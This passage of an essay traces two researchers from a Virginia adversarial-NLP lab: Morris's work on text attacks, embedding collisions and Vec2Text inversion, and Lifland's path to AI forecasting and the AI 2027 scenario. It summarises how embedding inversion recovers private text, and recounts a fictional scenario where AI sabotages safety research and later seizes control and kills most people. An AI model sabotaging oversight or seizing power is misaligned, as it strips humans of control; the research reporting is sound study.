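To find such texts, he used TextAttack to attack the encoder. The attack replaces words with their antonyms and succeeds if it changes at least three words while the similarity stays above a threshold. He ran it at many thresholds, alongside an ordinary synonym attack on a classifier. A good similarity check should accept many of the synonym attacks before it accepts many of the antonym ones. By that standard, the sentence encoder did better than BERTScore, another similarity measure, on all nine combinations of classifier and data set, though on one of them by only 0.383 to 0.382. Ordinary adversarial examples were more than twice as common as second-order ones.

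The method assumes that three antonyms are sure to change the meaning, which I think is too quick.

One of his examples turns a film that "may please those who love" blaring pop songs into one that may displease those who hate them, and the two changes largely cancel out.

Three years later, Morris and colleagues cited this paper in their account of Vec2Text for the point that two texts can "collide", having similar embeddings without a word in common. The other paper they cite there fits the point better, because Morris's own examples keep most of the original words. In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (2020), Song, Alexander Rush and Vitaly Shmatikov built unrelated texts that models treat as having the same meaning, and called them the inverse of adversarial examples. Rush and Shmatikov, who had made the point in the same autumn as Morris, became his advisers at Cornell and supervised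 Vec2Text.

Collisions matter because inversion needs each text to have its own embedding. If two texts had exactly the same embedding, no search could determine which one produced it. A similarity of 0.93 can spoil a constraint, but it doesn't prevent inversion. Vec2Text's first guesses typically score about 0.92 (with a different encoder, so the numbers are only roughly comparable), and the corrector uses the remaining difference to revise them.

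In principle, an embedding has enough capacity to represent every short text differently. Morris's 2024 essay for The Gradient, *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?*, calculates that an embedding of 768 32-bit numbers holds 24,576 bits. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 32-token text needs at most about 480 bits. Exact collisions, in which different texts have the same embedding, become unavoidable only beyond about 1,640 tokens, when possible texts outnumber possible embeddings. An embedder could still produce collisions between shorter texts, but Morris reports that the experiments found none.

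### Masking a text until nobody can identify its subject

Between the two came a project that plainly does use the Virginia work. Morris, Chiu and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Text Deidentification*, wanted to hide whom a document is about while deleting as little as possible. They trained a model to match Wikipedia biographies to profiles, then looked for the smallest set of masked words $z$ that pushes the right person $\hat{y}$ out of the model's top $K$ candidates for the text $x$:

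$$\min_z |z| \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{y} \notin \text{top-}K \text{ of } p(y \mid x, z)$$

The program masks whichever word most lowers the model's confidence in the right person, checks the ranking, and repeats until that person drops out. This fits TextAttack's definition of an attack, with masking as the transformation and anonymity as the goal, and the program uses TextAttack's search code. Beam search masked slightly fewer words than greedy search (15.0% versus 15.5%) but took more than three times as long, a trade-off similar to the one in Yoo's benchmark.

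The models could still identify the subjects of 80% of the biographies after every named person, place and organisation had been removed. Morris and colleagues got the rate below 1% by masking 43.5% of the words, while the best of the simpler methods had to mask 74.7%.

The subject, though, came from Cornell. Weill Cornell Medicine, the university's medical school, funded Morris's part, and the paper thanks two of the school's staff for influencing the direction of the research. The project may also have led Morris towards inversion, since its matching model embeds the masked biography, and that embedding held enough information to pick one person out of 728,321. Asking what else an embedding holds would be a natural next step, though Morris does not describe taking it.

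### Morris's own account

On the Latent Space podcast episode *Information Theory for Language Models* in July 2025, Morris explained how he chose the problem of recovering text from embeddings. He was a second-year student looking for an area that nobody else was working in, and his adviser had turned down a series of proposals before agreeing to this one. The problem mattered in practice because start-ups that store embeddings were raising a lot of money, and a count of the bits suggested that the text could be recovered. The score for overlap with the original text stayed around 30 out of 100 for months before reaching 97. In this account, Morris doesn't mention TextAttack or adversarial examples.

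Morris gives another source for the idea in his essay for The Gradient. Researchers had been reconstructing images from the internal representations of image models since the mid-2010s, and he asks why the same should not work for text. In 2020 Congzheng Song, the first author of the paper on collisions, and Ananth Raghunathan had already recovered many of the words in a text from its embedding, though not their order. In 2018 Shmatikov had co-written a study of what models leak during shared training. Even a student who arrived at Cornell with no experience of adversarial examples would have found most of the ideas behind Vec2Text there.

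Morris was also interested in sentence vectors before he worked with Qi. In a 2020 interview, Practical AI's *Attack of the C̶l̶o̶n̶e̶s̶ Text!*, he said that about two and a half years earlier he had tried an early kind of sentence embedding for a website that would gather and summarise medical research. That would have been around the start of 2018, and he began working with Qi in 2019. Wanting to use such vectors is different from wanting to reverse them, though, and it was in Virginia that he studied how they fail. He credits that study to discussions with Lifland, and thanks Qi and several others for similar conversations.

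Chandan Singh, an earlier student of Qi's, later became a co-author of Morris's as well, but is not an author of either inversion paper.

The case for Qi's influence is good for the deidentification paper, which reuses the lab's software, and weak for inversion. Vec2Text's inventors trace their approach to research on controlling what language models write, and their paper doesn't cite TextAttack, although both methods propose a text, query a model and keep what scores best. Morris probably did bring two years' practice at probing language models from outside with him from Virginia, though this is harder to document.

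### Later work

Vec2Text works only if the attacker knows which embedder produced the embeddings and can query it. In 2025 Morris and others addressed that limit with a system that translates one model's embeddings into another's without needing any text that both have embedded. It borrows from a method that learns to turn photographs of horses into zebras from separate sets of each. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and Morris, 2025) uses the probabilities from several steps of a language model's answer, where the earlier method used one step, and recovers hidden prompts better.

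Other researchers have taken up the problem. Xiao (2026), in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models*, reconstructs text with a different kind of generator. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, retrained Vec2Text on newer commercial embedders and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones exactly, ignoring capitalization. Stock phrases may explain part of the gap. On GTR-base, the embedder used for Vec2Text's original 92% result, the figures were 14.8% and 11.1%. Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five corrections, did not use beam search, and tested on texts unlike those in training, so the drop reflects the change in conditions more than any improvement in security.

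Morris has moved from studying what a model's outputs contain to studying what its parameters contain. In 2025, he and his co-authors trained models on random data, which models can only memorise, and estimated that GPT-style models store about 3.6 bits per parameter. In another 2025 paper, he and his co-authors tried to recover a model's training data from its parameters, the kind of extraction the inversion papers had set aside.

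He finished his PhD that year. In June 2026 the investment firm General Catalyst named him as a co-founder of Engram in *Our Investment in Engram*. According to AI Engineer, the company launched with $98 million to build models that learn an organisation's private documents and keep them in their parameters.

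## How Eli Lifland went from testing language models to forecasting AI

Morris kept experimenting on language models after he stopped attacking text, while Lifland now writes mostly about models that nobody has built yet. A TextAttack user can run an attack on BERT and count the reviews it gets wrong the same day. A timelines forecast is a probability distribution over when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as a 10% chance by mid-2027 and an even chance by 2030. Checking one takes years, and even then a single outcome is weak evidence of whether the probabilities were sensible. A scenario forecast is a dated story of how events might unfold, specific enough for readers to check later.

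### A thesis in two halves

Lifland's thesis, dated May 2020, combines a technical project with a study of technology and society. Qi advised the technical project, which is on the same subject as the *Reevaluating* paper. Rider Foley, of the university's Department of Engineering and Society, advised the study, which is about the political effects of language models.

In the abstract, Lifland plans a case study of three then-recent models, BERT, GPT-2 and GROVER, with interviews of people who built or used them. He worries mainly about automated disinformation. He mentions researchers who think progress will continue no matter what, and he also calls further improvement inevitable. Foley's half therefore assumes models will improve and examines how that would affect politics, whereas Lifland's later forecasts estimate how soon better models will arrive. Although the abstract contains no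 dates or probabilities, this half is closer to his later work than the half Qi advised.

### RAFT, Samotsvety and Sage

Lifland then worked as an engineer at Ought, a non-profit that was building Elicit, an AI research assistant. Qi's alumni page lists him at Facebook, but he has called Ought his first job. While there he co-wrote RAFT (Alex et al., 2021), a benchmark of 11 text classification tasks with practical uses, such as finding reports of harmful drug reactions. A model gets only 50 labelled examples of each task, and the organisers keep the test answers private.

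The F1 score combines the share of relevant cases a model finds with the share of its picks that are correct. GPT-3 averaged 0.63, and people without special expertise averaged 0.74. Models had the most trouble with long texts and tasks with many classes. About a year later, in 2022, another team's method, T-Few, beat the human score.

Meanwhile Lifland, Nuño Sempere and Misha Yagudin had been meeting every weekend to discuss questions on two public forecasting sites, Foretell and Good Judgment Open. They called themselves Samotsvety, and the team grew to about 15 people. Such sites typically grade forecasters by the Brier score,

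$$B = (p - o)^2$$

where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gave 80% to an event scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Samotsvety won Foretell's team competition by a wide margin. Foretell later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and when Kokotajlo and Lifland announced AI 2027 in 2025, Lifland was first on its all-time leaderboard. That is good evidence of skill on questions that resolve within months or a few years. It is much weaker evidence about the date of an AI that has no precedent.

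Lifland next co-founded Sage, a forecasting start-up, and worked there full-time. He still advises Sage, according to his profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

Lifland had doubts about tournament forecasting. Soon after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he told Ozzie Gooen, who also works on forecasting, that spending a few hours on each question often adds little on a subject as unsettled as AI risk. He thought months of research and a good way of breaking the problem down were more valuable there than the final number. He also wanted more people to write concrete stories of how AI might take over.

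### The scenario

Lifland helped write such a story, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It is a scenario forecast from the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, AI makes software research 50% faster in early 2026. A year later, the leading American company has almost automated coding, and China steals its model. AI systems then build better AI systems until, within about a year, they far surpass the best humans at every mental task.

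The company's staff find signs that their AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the company races on, and by 2030 the AIs run everything and kill almost everybody with a bioweapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, which works.

Lifland described his part in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). He wrote the first draft in early 2024 with a little help from Kokotajlo, worked on all parts of the later versions, and towards the end specialised in forecasting timelines and how fast AI would improve after automating coding. Those forecasts mostly explained the story's dates rather than set them, because moving the story by a year would have meant rewriting much of it.

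He also noted that a scenario will be too calm if its writer always picks the most likely next step. If each month has a 3% chance of some extraordinary event, the most likely version of any given month contains none, but the chance of at least one in two years is $1 - 0.97^{24}$, or about 52%. Lifland thinks AI 2027 probably erred toward being too calm.

The title *AI 2027* caused confusion about the forecasts behind it. When the scenario came out, Lifland and his coauthors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AI that matches people at almost everything, but their median forecasts were later, with Lifland's at about 2031. In January 2026, AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that newspapers had implied the team was confident of 2027.

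### From inputs to a date

In December 2025 the group replaced its original timelines model with the one that AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes. It works roughly like this:

1. The model projects the computing power and research staff of the leading AI company. Both grow more slowly in the 2030s, because neither investment nor hiring can keep up its present pace.
2. It turns these into effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by a factor for better algorithms and data.
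3. It turns effective compute into a time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. A horizon of two hours means that an AI succeeds half the time at coding tasks that take a skilled person two hours.
4. It finds when the horizon will be long enough for an Automated Coder, an AI so good that the company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
5. It feeds automation back into step 2. AI takes over coding and then "research taste", the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments, so that algorithms improve faster, while each further improvement becomes harder to find.
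6. It repeats the calculation with many different settings, which gives a spread of dates. Each forecaster then adjusts the result by hand.

Step 3 matters most. If every doubling of the horizon took the same amount of effective compute, growth would be exponential. Lifland puts 90% on something faster, in which each doubling takes a fixed fraction $r$ of what the last one took. If the first takes $d$ tenfold increases in effective compute, then infinitely many doublings take only

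$$d + dr + dr^2 + \dots = \frac{d}{1-r}$$

With $r = 0.9$, the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the length of the first step, and with $r = 0.99$, after a hundred times. So a small change in $r$, which nobody can measure well, can move the date by many years.

Lifland argues for a value below 1 because he thinks AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length, which amounts to an infinite horizon. He also thinks that going from hundred-year tasks to five-hundred-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks. To choose $r$, he wrote down how hard various jumps in task length seemed before he saw what dates they implied, and gave some weight to the past trend.

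### titotal's critique

A physicist who writes as titotal had criticized this kind of curve in June 2025. The original model gave nearly half its weight to a version in which each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whether it starts at an hour or a second. titotal argued that the curve had little evidence behind it and largely determined the model's answer.

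The team first replied that superhuman coders by 2027 were still a serious possibility and that its median forecast would not change much, then added that it might. Lifland posted his full response on 16 December 2025, according to the list of posts by his forum account, elifland. He told AXRP that he accepted some of the technical objections, and that another critic, Peter Johnson, had pointed out problems earlier. But he rejected nearly all of titotal's arguments against the value of such forecasts.

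On the shape of the curve, Lifland moved away from titotal's position. The original model split its weight almost evenly between exponential and faster-than-exponential growth, and in the new one he nearly doubled the share for the faster kind. How much the forecast depends on that choice also changed. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, called the dispute over the curve's shape one of the "huge weaknesses" of the time-horizon method and added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive.

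The one they prefer uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. If uplift minus one doubles every $D$ months, then the wait is

$$t = D \log_2 \frac{u_{AC} - 1}{u_{now} - 1}$$

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder and a doubling time of five months. Those estimates put the Automated Coder about 21 months away, in May 2028. Present uplift is hard to measure, though. One METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low, while Anthropic's staff estimated their own at about 4.

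The other method extrapolates the leading company's revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which the team found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the settings for all three, and Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before choosing his.

### Grading the scenario

Another way to forecast is to write a scenario with dates and then measure how far events lag behind it. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave each numerical prediction a speed in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, with 1 meaning exactly on schedule. They concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the predictions without numbers were on time.

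The figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Averages over categories of prediction ranged from 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the category averages, which were lower. With more data they later raised the estimate to about 75%, and by August the AI Futures Project put it at 70% to 90%. The scenario also wrongly predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, and its largest numerical error was in predicting public attention to AI.

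### The forecasts of 2026

Lifland's forecasts have moved in both directions since the scenario came out:

| Date | Milestone | Lifland's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Median 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Median 2032 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |

A superhuman coder is somewhat more capable than an Automated Coder. A superhuman AI researcher is more capable than either, so good that a company would rather keep its AIs than the world's best human research team. In 2025 the model's date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, which Lifland moved to 2030 to allow for mistakes he had not found. His August forecast gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070.

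In April, Lifland had already moved his forecast about a year and a half earlier, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The November change was larger. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) attributed a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI, which would put the world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario on that measure. Its authors all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all mental tasks before 2028. Lifland now expects a harder milestone at least two years sooner than he expected the easier one in August.

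It was also a failure for the model. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. The team kept the simulations that matched METR's estimate and got a median of February 2027, but that date relies on runs that were very unlikely under the model. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The team could not say with any confidence why the model had been wrong.

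Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. An AI that excels at that might still lack data from other fields, so surpassing all experts could take much longer. This is a good objection to the 35% to 65% figure, but it doesn't affect the forecast of a superhuman researcher. Tadepalli's other point, that some of the acceleration probably came from more computing power for experiments, does affect that forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thinks people should have shortened their timelines months before METR reported.

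### How much came from Virginia

Lifland's homepage lists TextAttack and RAFT together as robustness research, and his Hugging Face profile lists adversarial machine learning as an interest. He counts the lab's work as part of his record, but that doesn't mean it led him to forecasting.

The thesis and the grading of AI 2027 are also similar in method, though this is an interpretation and not Lifland's own account. The thesis tested whether reported successes were real, and the grading checks whether a widely noticed forecast is coming true. Both results depend on choices that are easy to overlook, such as a similarity threshold or a way of averaging. But checking claims like this is ordinary research practice, and forecasting tournaments teach it more directly because they score everyone who enters.

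Lifland mostly attributes his career choices to other influences. He says on his homepage that the ideas of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, have had a large effect on his career decisions. He told Gooen that after leaving Sage he was convinced AI was the most important problem to work on, and wrote a document called "Experiment: Becoming an AI Thinker" to test whether he was suited to it.

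He had planned to start with a set of debates about AI risk, but Yagudin suggested a report by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the funder Open Philanthropy, on whether AI that seeks power threatens humanity's survival. Carlsmith breaks a catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and multiplies their probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

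The steps in Carlsmith's report run from powerful AI becoming possible, through incentives to build it and the difficulty of making it safe, to humanity permanently losing control. Lifland and Yagudin read the report in sections, wrote down their views and argued about them for an hour and a half, three or four times a week, for about six weeks. Then they went through other people's reviews of it. In his September 2022 review, Lifland put the risk at 30%, compared with Carlsmith's original 5%. This work looks much more like training for the AI Futures Model than anything in TextAttack does, since it involved breaking a distant event into parts, estimating the probability of each and defending the estimates.

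In the same interview, Lifland said there were "precisely zero good alignment benchmarks", meaning tests of whether an AI has the goals its developers intended. He had worked on adversarial robustness testing himself and said such tests might be related, but he preferred something closer to the final problem. In his example, an AI learns to reach a blue circle in a maze, and researchers have to predict, before running it on a new maze, whether it has learned to look for blue things or for circles.

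On AXRP, he advised newcomers to start by criticising other people's work, as he had done with Carlsmith's report and two other works on the long-term future and AI. He did not mention Qi or the lab there, or when he described the trial to Gooen. But Gooen had asked how he learned about AI safety, not who taught him to do research, so the omission is only weak evidence against Qi's influence.
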